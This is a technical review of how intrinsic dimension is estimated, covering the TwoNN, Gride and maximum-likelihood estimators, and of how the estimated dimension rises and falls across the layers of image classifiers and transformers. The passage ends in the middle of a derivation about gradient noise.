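# The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension across the layers of image classifiers, protein transformers and image transformers

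## How the dimension of a layer's activity is defined and estimated

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe them locally. A train's position on a winding mountain railway can be given by latitude, longitude and altitude, but the distance along the track is enough to fix it, so the set of possible positions has intrinsic dimension one. Researchers apply the same idea to the lists of numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated the dimension of these lists layer by layer in networks that classify photographs. The estimate rose in the early layers and fell toward the output, a profile they called the hunchback. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani,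 Doimo and colleagues (2023) measured related profiles in networks that model proteins and generate images.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that in most common architectures the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the rising half of the profile must come from something else. This gives reason to doubt that the profile shows a network first spreading out its input and then reducing it to what matters for the task, since that interpretation assumes the estimates track the true dimension. Interpreting the profile therefore requires understanding how the estimators work and where they go wrong.

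### Layers and representations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers are called activations, and the list a layer produces for one input is that layer's representation of the input. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well enough.

Each layer represents an input as a long list of numbers, and the length of the list can change from layer to layer. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, takes in a photograph as 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). Its representation has 802,816 numbers after the first pooling layer, which shrinks the image grid by summarising neighbouring positions, and 4,096 in the last hidden layer, just before the output. If 2,000 photographs are run through the network, each layer produces 2,000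 points in a space with one coordinate for each number in that layer's representation. Intrinsic dimension is a property of this cloud of points, not of a single representation.

VGG-16 is a convolutional network, meaning that most of its layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image. It learned from about 1.2 million training photographs in ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 categories. The training was supervised, meaning that each photograph came with its correct category.

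A transformer cuts its input into tokens, such as the amino acids of a protein or the pixels of an image, and keeps a separate list of numbers for each token. Each of its blocks mixes information between tokens through self-attention, then processes each token's list on its own. Valeriani and colleagues studied transformers trained by self-supervision, which means they learned without labels by predicting hidden or next parts of their input. ESM-2, a family of protein models, learned to fill in hidden amino acids, and Image GPT learned to predict the next pixel colour.

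Proteins differ in length, so their raw representations differ in size and the distances between them can't be computed directly. Valeriani and colleagues therefore averaged the token vectors within each sequence, which gives one point per protein or image. They report the dimension of the set of these averaged points.

### Intrinsic dimension and linear dimension

A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even when it is rolled into a loose spiral. Each point on the rolled sheet has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers, the distances along and across the paper, are enough to locate it.

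Schulte and Rügamer work with an exact version of this idea, the pointwise dimension. Let $P(x,r)$ be the share of all the data that lies within distance $r$ of a point $x$. On a curve that share grows in proportion to $r$, on a sheet in proportion to $r^2$, in a solid in proportion to $r^3$. The dimension is the exponent, in the limit of very small distances:

$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\ln P(x,r)}{\ln r}$$

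The true dimension is this limit. A finite sample can't reach it, because there are no more points to count at scales smaller than the distance between neighbouring points. An estimator instead uses the smallest distances in the sample, so its estimate may not be close to the true dimension. This error causes most of the difficulties in the field.

Linear dimension is an older and cruder measure. Principal component analysis finds the straight direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then repeatedly finds the direction at right angles to the previous ones that carries most of the remaining variance. The linear dimension is the number of these components needed to reach a set share of the variance, usually 90%. It is generally three for the rolled sheet, because the spiral spreads out in all three directions. A curved sheet can have a high linear dimension because this measure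 counts the dimensions of the flat space needed to hold the whole cloud.

In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues found that about 200 principal components were needed to explain 90% of the variance, while the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 18. To check whether their estimator gives low values for any data this high-dimensional, they generated a synthetic Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations as the real representations. The estimate for the synthetic data was two orders of magnitude higher and kept growing as they added points, while the estimate for the real data stayed low and stable. The low estimate therefore depends on how the real points are arranged, which Ansuini and colleagues attribute to curvature. Clustering might also contribute, since a set of tight clusters scattered in many directions also has a high linear dimension and a low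 local one.

### The TwoNN estimator

Both sets of layer profiles come from TwoNN, an estimator that needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method.

Pick a point, and let $r_1$ be the distance to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ the distance to the second nearest. Write $m=r_2/r_1$, which is never below 1. Now suppose that the density of points is constant around the chosen point, at least as far out as the second neighbour, and draw the ball of radius $r_2$. Exactly one other point lies inside it. With constant density, that point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio $m$ exceeds some number $t$ exactly when the inner point lies within $r_2/t$ of the centre, that is, inside a smaller ball. In $d$ dimensions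 the volume of a ball goes as the $d$-th power of its radius, so the smaller ball fills a fraction $t^{-d}$ of the larger one. Hence

$$P(m>t)=t^{-d}$$

This is a Pareto distribution whose only unknown is $d$. It doesn't depend on the density of the points, because packing them twice as close shrinks both distances by the same factor. For the same reason, a layer that doubles every activation doesn't change the estimate.

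Getting $d$ from data takes one more step. If $P(m>t)=t^{-d}$, then $\ln m$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The likelihood of $N$ observed ratios is $d^N\prod m_i^{-(d+1)}$, and setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln m_i}$$

which is just one over the average of the logs.

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077, which add up to 0.423, so the estimated dimension is 5 divided by 0.423, or about 11.8. Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error is roughly $\hat d/\sqrt N$, which is more than 5 here but would be under 0.3 with 2,000 points and the same average. The single ratio of 1.20 also has a large effect on the result. Without it, the estimate would be 16.6.

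Facco and colleagues were wary of large ratios for this reason. Their original method sorts the ratios and plots $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln m$, where $F$ is the fraction of points whose ratio is no larger than $m$. They then fit a straight line through the origin, whose slope is $d$. Before fitting, they discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios. This made little difference on 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube (with opposite faces joined, so that it has no edges), where the estimate moved from 14.09 to 13.91, and none on a rolled sheet, where it stayed at 2.01. On a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, however, it raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

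Ansuini and colleagues ran TwoNN on about 10,000 points with 100,000 coordinates each in a few seconds on a desktop computer. The number of coordinates doesn't reduce accuracy, because the method uses only the distances between points. Their tests on artificial data of known dimension in a 100,000-dimensional space showed no significant loss of accuracy.

The estimator is less reliable when the intrinsic dimension is high, because the typical ratio is then close to 1. Setting $t^{-d}$ equal to one half gives the median ratio, $2^{1/d}$. For $d=2$ this is 1.41, so the second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first. For $d=20$ it is 1.035, and for $d=100$ it is 1.007. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, inverts this relation to get the estimate $\ln 2/\ln m$ from one observed ratio. Telling 100 dimensions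 from 120 requires detecting a difference of about 0.1% in the typical ratio, so small distortions cause large errors. If a flaw in the data added 0.002 to every $\ln m$, a true dimension of 2 would be estimated as 1.99, 20 as 19.2, and 100 as 83.

### Estimators that use more neighbours

TwoNN belongs to a family. An older relative, the maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel, uses the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to the first $k$ neighbours of a point:

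$$\hat d_k=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}$$

Given the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, the $k-1$ nearer ones are treated as uniformly distributed within the ball of that radius. If the first four neighbours lie at distances 1.00, 1.06, 1.10 and 1.15, the logarithms of the ratios of the fourth distance to the other three are 0.140, 0.081 and 0.044. Their mean is 0.0886, and its reciprocal gives an estimate of about 11.3 for the dimension at this point.

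Getting one number for the whole data set requires combining the estimates from all the points. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, follow a correction by MacKay and Ghahramani and average the inverses $1/\hat d_k$, then invert the result, rather than averaging the estimates themselves. With $k=2$, the smallest possible value, this gives exactly $N/\sum\ln m_i$, the likelihood form of TwoNN.

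Gride, short for generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, came from Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. It keeps TwoNN's idea of a single ratio per point but takes it between more distant neighbours: the fourth over the second, the eighth over the fourth, and in general $m_k=r_{2k}/r_k$. The derivation in Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis completed in 2022, goes through volumes. With constant density, the volumes of the successive shells between one neighbour and the next are independent exponential variables. The ball out to neighbour $k$ is a sum of $k$ of them, and the shell from neighbour $k$ to neighbour $2k$ is a sum of another $k$. The ratio of shell to ball equals $m_k^d-1$, and working out its distribution gives

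$$p(m_k)=\frac{d\,(m_k^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,m_k^{(2k-1)d+1}}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For $k=1$ this is the Pareto law of TwoNN again. For larger $k$ there is no closed formula for the best $d$, but the likelihood has a single maximum and a computer finds it in a fraction of a second.

As $k$ grows, the distribution narrows, so each ratio carries more information about $d$, but the assumption of constant density must hold over a wider neighbourhood. Doimo shows how this can go wrong with a uniform two-dimensional sample, for which Gride with $k=256$ returned 1.930 with a 95% margin of 0.001. The margin covers random error under the model but not error in the model itself.

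### Dependence on scale

The estimated dimension of a dataset depends on the distance scale at which it is measured. A sheet of paper about a tenth of a millimetre thick looks three-dimensional at distances of a hundredth of a millimetre and two-dimensional at a centimetre. In real data, noise has the same effect as the paper's thickness. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, explain that the estimate is usually high at small distances because noise pushes points off the underlying surface in every direction, and can be wrongly high again at large distances because the surface bends. They warn that an estimate quoted without its scale can mislead.

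TwoNN measures dimension at the scale of the typical distance to the second neighbour, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the sample is large enough, this distance becomes so small that TwoNN measures the noise. Facco and colleagues show this using 50,000 points on a plane, with faint noise added in 20 directions. For about 1,000 of the points, the estimate is 2, the number of directions in which the data vary by a useful amount. Adding more points raises the estimate. With infinite data, it would converge on the true dimension, which counts the noise directions as well as the useful ones.

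Their remedy is to estimate the dimension on all the points, then on random halves, quarters and so on, and to plot the estimate against the number of points. A plateau means that the dimension is well defined over that range of scales. For 1,032 images of the digit 2 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they found a plateau at a dimension of 13.4 using 300 to 500 images. The full set gave a higher estimate, which they attribute to noise.

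Thinning discards data, and a few unusually close pairs can spoil the result. Doimo compared it with Gride, which keeps all the points and reaches larger scales by using more distant neighbours, on 20,000 points from a one-dimensional spiral in a plane, with noise of a known size added. TwoNN on thinned samples still indicated two dimensions rather than one when the average neighbour distance was around four times the noise, while Gride already indicated one dimension at about three times. The gain is modest, but a wider plateau helps because real data sets often show no clear one.

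Di Noia and colleagues let the neighbourhood size vary from point to point. Their procedure starts with a TwoNN estimate, then adds neighbours around each point, one at a time, until a statistical test rejects constant density. It re-estimates the dimension from the resulting neighbourhoods and repeats both steps until the estimate stabilises. They acknowledge that the user must still choose the test's significance level.

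Ansuini and colleagues applied the thinning check to their layers. On a version of VGG-16 that they had adapted to 1,440 computer-generated views of 40 objects, the estimates were stable over a wide range of sample sizes. Doimo later repeated the check on ResNet152, a much deeper classifier, with 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The TwoNN and Gride estimates both fell as the neighbourhoods grew, and they fell more steeply where they were high to begin with, so the check works less well in the layers where the dimension peaks.

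### Why high estimates are lower bounds

Noise inflates the estimate, but in high dimensions a stronger effect lowers it. Doimo drew 32,000 points uniformly from cubes of known dimension and estimated the dimension with Gride. For the two-dimensional cube, Gride returned 1.97 using the nearest neighbours and 1.98 using neighbours 16 and 32. For the 50-dimensional cube, it returned 34 using the nearest neighbours and 30 using neighbours 16 and 32.

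The underestimate comes from the edge of the distribution. Near a face of the cube, part of the ball around a point sticks out into empty space, and more of it does so as the ball grows. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than $r^d$, which makes the ratios too large and the estimate too small. Only 19% of a square lies within a twentieth of its width from a side, but 99.5% of a 50-dimensional cube lies that close to a face. Nearest neighbours are also far apart in high dimensions. Dividing a unit square evenly among 32,000 points gives each a cell 0.006 wide, but in a 50-dimensional unit cube each cell is 0.81 wide. Halving that width would take $2^{50}$ times as many points.

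(Facco and colleagues wrote in 2017 that sharp boundaries make TwoNN overestimate. That is hard to square with the argument above or with the later measurements. Hadfield also found underestimation on synthetic data and remarks that it seems to be well known.)

Ansuini and colleagues knew that their method underestimates high dimensions. On test data, their estimates stayed very close to the true dimension below about 20, and they ask readers to treat anything higher as a lower bound. They call the underestimation moderate, but Schulte and Rügamer show that it grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Schulte and Rügamer also point out that modern image models have representations with thousands of coordinates, so the true dimension could be high.

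Because these estimates are lower bounds, a higher estimate doesn't guarantee a higher true dimension. If one layer has an estimate of 60 and the next has an estimate of 100, the true values are at least 60 and at least 100, and the first could well be larger. To infer a rise or fall from the estimates, many users of the method assume that the error is similar in both layers, or at least doesn't change their order. This assumption is much safer for the low estimates near a classifier's output than for the high estimates in its early layers.

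### The dimension of raw images

Even before a network processes them, images have an intrinsic dimension well below their number of pixels. Pope and colleagues estimated it for seven widely used image datasets with the maximum-likelihood estimator, using four values of $k$.

| Collection | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
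| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

The largest estimate, 43, is far smaller than the 150,528 numbers that make up an ImageNet photograph. But changing $k$ alone moves the estimate for ImageNet from 26 to 43 and for MNIST from 7 to 13. The choice of $k$ barely changes the order of the collections. Pope and colleagues say it has no effect on the order, but CelebA is below CIFAR-100 for the two smaller values of $k$ and above it for the two larger ones. Comparisons between collections therefore look safe only when the gap between their estimates is large.

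There is no obvious correction either. On MNIST, these estimates rise as the neighbourhood widens, but Doimo's estimates for images of the digit 1 alone fell from 13 to 8 as it widened. The samples and ranges of scale differ, so the results needn't contradict each other, but they don't provide a rule of thumb for the direction of the error.

Pope and colleagues tested the maximum-likelihood estimator on realistic images of known dimension. They generated the images with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, and froze all but 10 of those numbers. The resulting pictures of dogs can vary in at most 10 independent ways, and the estimates settled around 10. This is good evidence that the estimator works on natural-looking images of low dimension, but it doesn't show whether it works above 20. In their preliminary experiments, TwoNN gave no reasonable estimate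 for some natural and synthetic images, which is a slight concern because many of the layer profiles rely on it.

### Layer-to-layer overlap and label overlap

Dimension doesn't measure which points are close to each other. A layer could shuffle the images' positions in the cloud without changing the dimension. Valeriani and colleagues therefore also track neighbours, using two quantities that range from 0 to 1.

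Layer-to-layer overlap is the average share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next. Let $A^l_{ij}$ be 1 if point $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $i$ at layer $l$, and 0 otherwise. Then for $N$ points

$$\chi_k^{l,l+1}=\frac1N\sum_i\frac1k\sum_j A^l_{ij}A^{l+1}_{ij}$$

For example, with $k=5$, a photograph of a beagle might have photographs a, b, c, d and e as its nearest neighbours at layer 10, and a, b, c, f and g at layer 11. Three of the five neighbours are the same, so this photograph contributes 0.6. If a second photograph keeps four of its five neighbours and contributes 0.8, the overlap averaged over the two photographs is 0.7. A high overlap means that the layer left most neighbours the same, however much it changed the individual activations.

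Label overlap is the average share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point. The formula is the same, except that the second matrix has a 1 wherever two points share a label. If four of the beagle's five nearest neighbours at layer 11 are also beagles, its share is 0.8, whether or not they are the same four as before. Label overlap measures semantic grouping, the degree to which inputs that mean the same thing to people lie close together in a representation. Computing it requires labels only after training, so it can also be used on networks trained without them.

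Whether a share of matching neighbours is high depends on the data. For the image transformers, Valeriani and colleagues used $k=30$ and 90,000 photographs, 300 from each of 300 categories, so a randomly picked neighbour would have the same label about one time in 300. For proteins they used $k=10$ and labelled each protein by its superfamily, a group of proteins that share a distant ancestor. Each superfamily had at least ten members. In a superfamily of exactly ten, each protein has only nine relatives, so at most nine of its ten neighbours can match and its share cannot exceed 0.9.

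## Measurements across the layers of trained image classifiers

### A network adapted to forty objects

Ansuini and colleagues first measured a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, which they adapted to a small set of computer-generated images. The set contained 1,440 images of 40 objects, each shown in 36 views that differed in rotation, position and size. They replaced the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers after it, trained the new layers on 30 views of each object, and left the earlier layers unchanged. The adapted network correctly classified about 88% of the views it had not seen.

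The estimated dimension rose between the input and the first pooling layer, then fell at every later layer measured. By the fourth pooling layer it was about 19, in a representation of about 100,000 numbers. Training on the 40 objects can't explain the rise, because it didn't change the layers where the rise happens. The rise came from filters learned from photographs and applied to rendered images that weren't used to train them.

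### Fourteen ImageNet classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues repeated the measurement on 14 standard image classifiers of the 2010s, all already trained on ImageNet, because results from one network and one small set of images are weak evidence. The 14 were AlexNet (2012), eight versions of VGG with 11 to 19 layers, and five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. Each block in a ResNet adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

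They took 500 images from each of the seven largest ImageNet categories, which are five dog breeds, koalas and butterflies. For each category and layer, they estimated the dimension on five random draws of 450 of the 500 images and averaged the results. A network's profile is the mean over the seven categories.

Each cloud of points therefore contained a single category. At a given layer, the estimate for koalas reflects how many ways the network's representations of koala photographs vary, for example with pose, lighting or background. It doesn't measure how far koalas lie from butterflies, so the later fall in these profiles can't come from the network sorting images into separate clusters by category. The measurement on the 40 objects, by contrast, put all the objects into one cloud. A third measurement, which Ansuini and colleagues used to relate the last-layer dimension to accuracy,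 also combined categories, using images from all 1,000.

The 14 intrinsic-dimension profiles nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth, the share of the network an image has passed through. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the dimension peaked between 100 and 120 at relative depths of 0.2 to 0.4. It then fell to low values in all the networks, often around ten at the output. The position of the peak thus depends on relative depth rather than on the number of layers, since 0.2 to 0.4 corresponds to roughly layers 4 to 7 of an 18-layer network but layers 30 to 61 of a 152-layer one.

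The peak values are less reliable than the position of the peak, because the estimator underestimates high dimensions, especially with as few as 450 points. This is a much larger problem than the random error, which is only about 5 for an estimate of 110 and shrinks further when averaged over categories.

Two networks departed from the pattern. AlexNet's estimate rose much less than the others', and its seven single-category curves had broadly the same shape, so one odd category wasn't responsible. A small network trained on MNIST, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, showed no rise. Its estimate was about 13 for the raw digits and did not go above that in the early layers. Ansuini and colleagues suspect that photographs, unlike digits, vary mostly in features such as luminance that the early layers remove. The fall was more general than the rise and appeared in every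 network they examined that had been trained on correct labels, though not in one that they trained on shuffled labels.

### Random weights and layer width

To check whether the profile came from the architecture rather than from training, Ansuini and colleagues also measured VGG-16 with random weights. The profile was nearly flat. Training had greatly raised the estimated intrinsic dimension in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer.

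They attribute the flat profile to random layers acting roughly like rotations. A rotation preserves the distances between points, so TwoNN gives the same estimate before and after it, and the low estimate for the input stays low through the last layer. Real layers also set negative activations to zero and pool neighbouring positions, so this explanation can only be approximately right.

Layer width was another possible explanation. VGG-16 is widest at the first pooling layer, and each of the next three pooling layers has half as many activations as the one before. If the estimate simply followed the width, it would peak at the first pooling layer. In the single-category measurements on ImageNet, it went on rising after the width had begun to shrink. (The 40-object profile couldn't have settled this, because there the estimate and the width peaked at the same layer.)

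A second group reached similar conclusions in the same year with other estimators, but their untrained networks behaved differently. In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a ResNet on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They estimated the dimension of each class at a local and a global scale, then averaged over classes. The local estimate uses the distribution of distances from each point to its nearest neighbour. For the global estimate, they linked each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, measured distances along the links, and found the dimension of the sphere with the most similar distribution of distances.

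In both trained networks, both estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Recanatesi and colleagues found that setting negative activations to zero multiplied the estimate by 1.16 ± 0.19 on average, while most of the reduction came from the multiplication by the weights just before that step. Part of the fall at the very end occurred because their networks went from 64 units in the last hidden layer to 10 at the output, so the output dimension could not exceed 10. The ImageNet classifiers had between 512 and 4,096 units in the last hidden layer and 1,000 at the output, so the limit on their output dimension was much higher.

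Intrinsic dimension varied across the layers of the untrained networks too. In the ResNet with random weights, the local estimate rose almost steadily from layer to layer, while the global estimate rose and then fell. Convolutional layers tended to raise the local estimate and fully connected layers to lower it, with or without training. Training lowered the local estimate considerably in the final layers and raised it slightly in the early ones.

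The choice of images doesn't explain the disagreement, because Ansuini and colleagues also found a flat profile in an untrained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The remaining possible explanations are the architecture and the estimators. The flat baseline is a result for VGG-16 measured with TwoNN, and random weights alone can apparently produce part of the rise-then-fall profile in some networks. Both groups agree that training lowers the local estimate near the end of the network.

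### Linear dimension and the case for curvature

Ansuini and colleagues think that the points in VGG-16's last hidden layer lie on a curved surface. One reason is that the layer's linear dimension is about 200, while its TwoNN estimate is only about 18. Another is that the variances of the principal components shrink smoothly. If the points lay on a flat 18-dimensional surface with a little noise, the variances would drop suddenly after the first 18 or so components.

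The profile of linear dimension across the layers of VGG-16 also had much the same shape in trained and untrained networks. Only the TwoNN estimates showed the effect of training.

In *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, Kaufman and Azencot (2023) set out to measure curvature, which none of the measurements above capture. Real image collections are too sparse for this, so they generated close neighbours for each image. They split the image into components with singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, and deleted every possible combination of the ten weakest components, which gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ nearly identical copies. They then ran the copies through the network and examined the resulting small patch of points at each layer.

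Near a given point, they choose $d$ axes along the surface and treat every remaining coordinate as a function of position $u$ on those axes. A quadratic fit gives

$$f^\alpha(u)\approx f^\alpha(0)+u^\top\nabla f^\alpha+\tfrac12\,u^\top H^\alpha u$$

where $\alpha$ numbers the remaining coordinates. The matrix $H^\alpha$ describes how the surface bends away in that coordinate, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. For a circle of radius $r$ the curvature is $1/r$. Kaufman and Azencot average the absolute values over all coordinates and images.

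In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, this average curvature rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output. Nearly all of the increase came in two jumps, one at the first block and one between the last hidden layer and the output, with a long plateau between them. Six networks from the VGG and ResNet families had the same step-like profile on CIFAR-10 and similar ones on CIFAR-100. In untrained VGG networks, curvature fell almost to zero in the second half of the network, so the high final curvature results from training.

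This only partly supports the claim that the late representations are highly curved, although Kaufman and Azencot take it as confirmation. The gap between 200 and 18 occurred in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, but in Kaufman and Azencot's networks the curvature is still modest in the last hidden layer and jumps only at the output. They also found no correlation across the layers of the ResNet18 between curvature and the gap between linear and estimated dimension. The gap was large in the first two layers, although the curvature was very low in the first.

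The two results may be compatible. A gently curving line can still spread into many dimensions if it is long enough. The gap therefore depends on the size of the cloud as well as on how sharply it bends, so a large gap is poor evidence for sharp bending.

The curvature values have three limitations. Doubling every activation halves the curvature, so a jump between layers can partly reflect a change in the size of the activations. The number of axes $d$ comes from TwoNN, so errors in the estimated dimension also affect the curvature. At the input, each copy is the original minus some of the same few components, which makes the patch flat almost by construction. The first jump may therefore reflect how the copies were made more than the curvature of photographs.

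### Does recognising 1,000 categories require ten dimensions?

Ansuini and colleagues argue that an output dimension of about ten is what one should expect. If each independent direction can take two values, $d$ directions can distinguish $2^d$ categories. A network that recognises $N$ categories then needs

$$d\ge\log_2 N$$

For 1,000 categories this is 9.97, close to the estimates for the output layer.

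The argument assumes a binary code, and nothing in a classifier enforces one. Suppose a network places its 1,000 categories at equal intervals around a circle of radius one, with category $j$ at the angle $\theta_j=2\pi j/1000$. Let the score for category $j$ be the linear function

$$s_j(x)=x_1\cos\theta_j+x_2\sin\theta_j$$

An image placed exactly at category $j$ gets a score of 1 for that category and about 0.99998 for each of its two neighbours on the circle. The correct category therefore scores highest, and this is true for every category. A linear readout can thus separate 1,000 categories in two dimensions, and the circle has an intrinsic dimension of only one.

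A trained network is unlikely to look like this, because the winning margin is only about 0.00002 and real images of a category would scatter by much more than that. Giving each category more room takes more dimensions, and the number of well-separated positions grows exponentially with the dimension. So the argument probably holds in a practical form, where the necessary dimension increases with the logarithm of the number of categories. But the base of that logarithm depends on how much the images scatter, so there is no reason for it to be two.

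The bound also concerns how 1,000 categories are arranged relative to each other, but the layer profiles were measured on clouds that each contain a single category. Even if the categories did sit at the corners of a ten-dimensional cube, the koala images could vary around their corner in one direction or in fifty. The agreement between 9.97 and the measured values therefore looks like a coincidence.

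### Natural and medical images

All 14 classifiers had been trained on the same collection of photographs. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, instead trained three VGGs and three ResNets on each of 11 collections, four of natural images and seven of medical scans. Each task was to distinguish two classes, which were randomly chosen categories for the natural images and diagnostic classes, such as cancer and no cancer, for the scans. Their main results use 1,750 training images per task and the maximum-likelihood estimator with 20 neighbours. The table gives the peak dimension and its relative depth, averaged over the six networks.

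| Images | Peak dimension | Relative depth of peak |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.65 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 26 | 0.77 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-ray | 34 | 0.40 |
| Knee X-ray | 26 | 0.65 |
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0.23 |
| Brain MRI | 21 | 0.40 |
| Bone and joint X-ray | 21 | 0.40 |
| Brain CT | 17 | 0.33 |
| Prostate MRI | 6 | 0.05 |

Intrinsic dimension peaked at an average relative depth of 0.57 for natural images and 0.35 for medical ones. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that diagnosis relies on less abstract features, which a network can compute in fewer layers.

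The results for individual datasets support this only weakly. Intrinsic dimension peaks at 0.40 for ImageNet, the only natural dataset with large photographs, and for three of the seven medical datasets. Without prostate MRI, which peaks almost at the input, the medical average is also 0.40. CIFAR-10 and SVHN raise the natural average. Their images are 32 pixels wide, and Konz and Mazurowski enlarged them to 224, so each original pixel covers a block of about seven by seven. Early filters that cover only a few pixels at a time detect little detail in such an image, which might delay the peak for reasons unrelated to abstraction.

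The peak dimension for ImageNet, 39, is also far below the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues reported for the same families of networks. The studies used different estimators, numbers of categories per cloud and amounts of training data. Using 20 neighbours probably explains at least some of the gap, since a wider neighbourhood lowers the estimate in high dimensions. Profiles from these studies can be compared in shape but not in height.

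Their other finding, that collections whose raw images have a higher estimated dimension also reach a higher peak dimension, holds up better. With peak dimension averaged over networks, the correlation was $r=0.89$ over the 11 collections. The peak was roughly double the raw value, but that factor depends on how one estimates the raw dimension. With the raw values that Pope and colleagues obtained for whole collections, using the same number of neighbours, the ratio would be 0.9 for ImageNet and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

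### Attention heads in vision transformers

Image classifiers now include vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, the tokens are patches of a photograph. In each block, several attention heads perform self-attention in parallel, and each adds its result to a running total. A small network called an MLP then processes each token separately and adds its own result.

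In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) estimated the dimension of what each attention head adds in five vision transformers with 24 blocks each. They used 80,000 ImageNet photographs from all categories. Of the five models, CLIP and OpenCLIP were trained to match pictures with captions, BLIP was trained on pictures and captions in a similar way, ViT was trained to classify labelled photographs, and DINOv2 was trained on images alone by self-supervision.

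In all five, the TwoNN estimate for the heads tended to rise through the first half of the network and fall toward the last few blocks. The linear dimension, here the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, kept rising. A single principal component explained about half of a head's variance in the early blocks and about a tenth in the late blocks.

Basile and colleagues also give values for the MLPs, block by block:

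| Model | Trained on | First block | Highest (block) | Last block | Linear dimension, first and last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 12.6 | 36.0 (16) | 19.5 | 8, 533 |
| OpenCLIP | Captions | 9.0 | 31.3 (10) | 17.6 | 6, 474 |
| BLIP | Captions | 15.4 | 27.1 (17) | 16.0 | 27, 184 |
| ViT | Labels | 13.0 | 45.4 (15) | 19.1 | 31, 922 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 10.3 | 25.3 (12) | 15.4 | 12, 917 |

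The peaks lie at relative depths between about 0.4 and 0.7, later than in the convolutional classifiers. Not every curve has a single peak. OpenCLIP's estimate drops from 31 to 21 by block 16, climbs back to 30 at block 19, falls to 12 at block 21, and then doubles before the end.

DINOv2 was trained without labels or captions, so a late fall in intrinsic dimension doesn't require either. But these numbers measure what each head adds to the accumulated representation, not the representation itself. The outputs of the last heads could vary in few directions while the accumulated representation still varies in many, so the head profiles are less comparable to the convolutional ones than their similar shape suggests.

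Basile and colleagues interpret the widening gap between linear and estimated dimension as increasing curvature. Kaufman and Azencot's measurements called the same inference into question for a convolutional network. The 99% threshold also widens the gap, because it counts many components that carry very little variance. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), presents the same head measurements without adding new ones.

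### What finished networks can reveal about cause

Nearly all of these profiles come from fully trained networks, so they can show that a late fall is common but not why it happens. A low dimension might help a network classify, it might be a by-product of classifying well, or training might produce both. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one doesn't separate these possibilities, because training changes the weights, the accuracy and the arrangement of the points together. Comparing architectures has the same weakness, because networks such as ResNet152 and AlexNet differ in many ways.

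Recanatesi and colleagues propose a mechanism of the third kind. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time, so each adjustment contains some noise. To see what the noise does, they analyse a network with one hidden layer and add random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to its output weights. Let $h^\mu$ be the hidden representation of example $\mu$, and $L_0$ the squared error without noise. Averaging over the noise gives, up to a constant factor in the second term,

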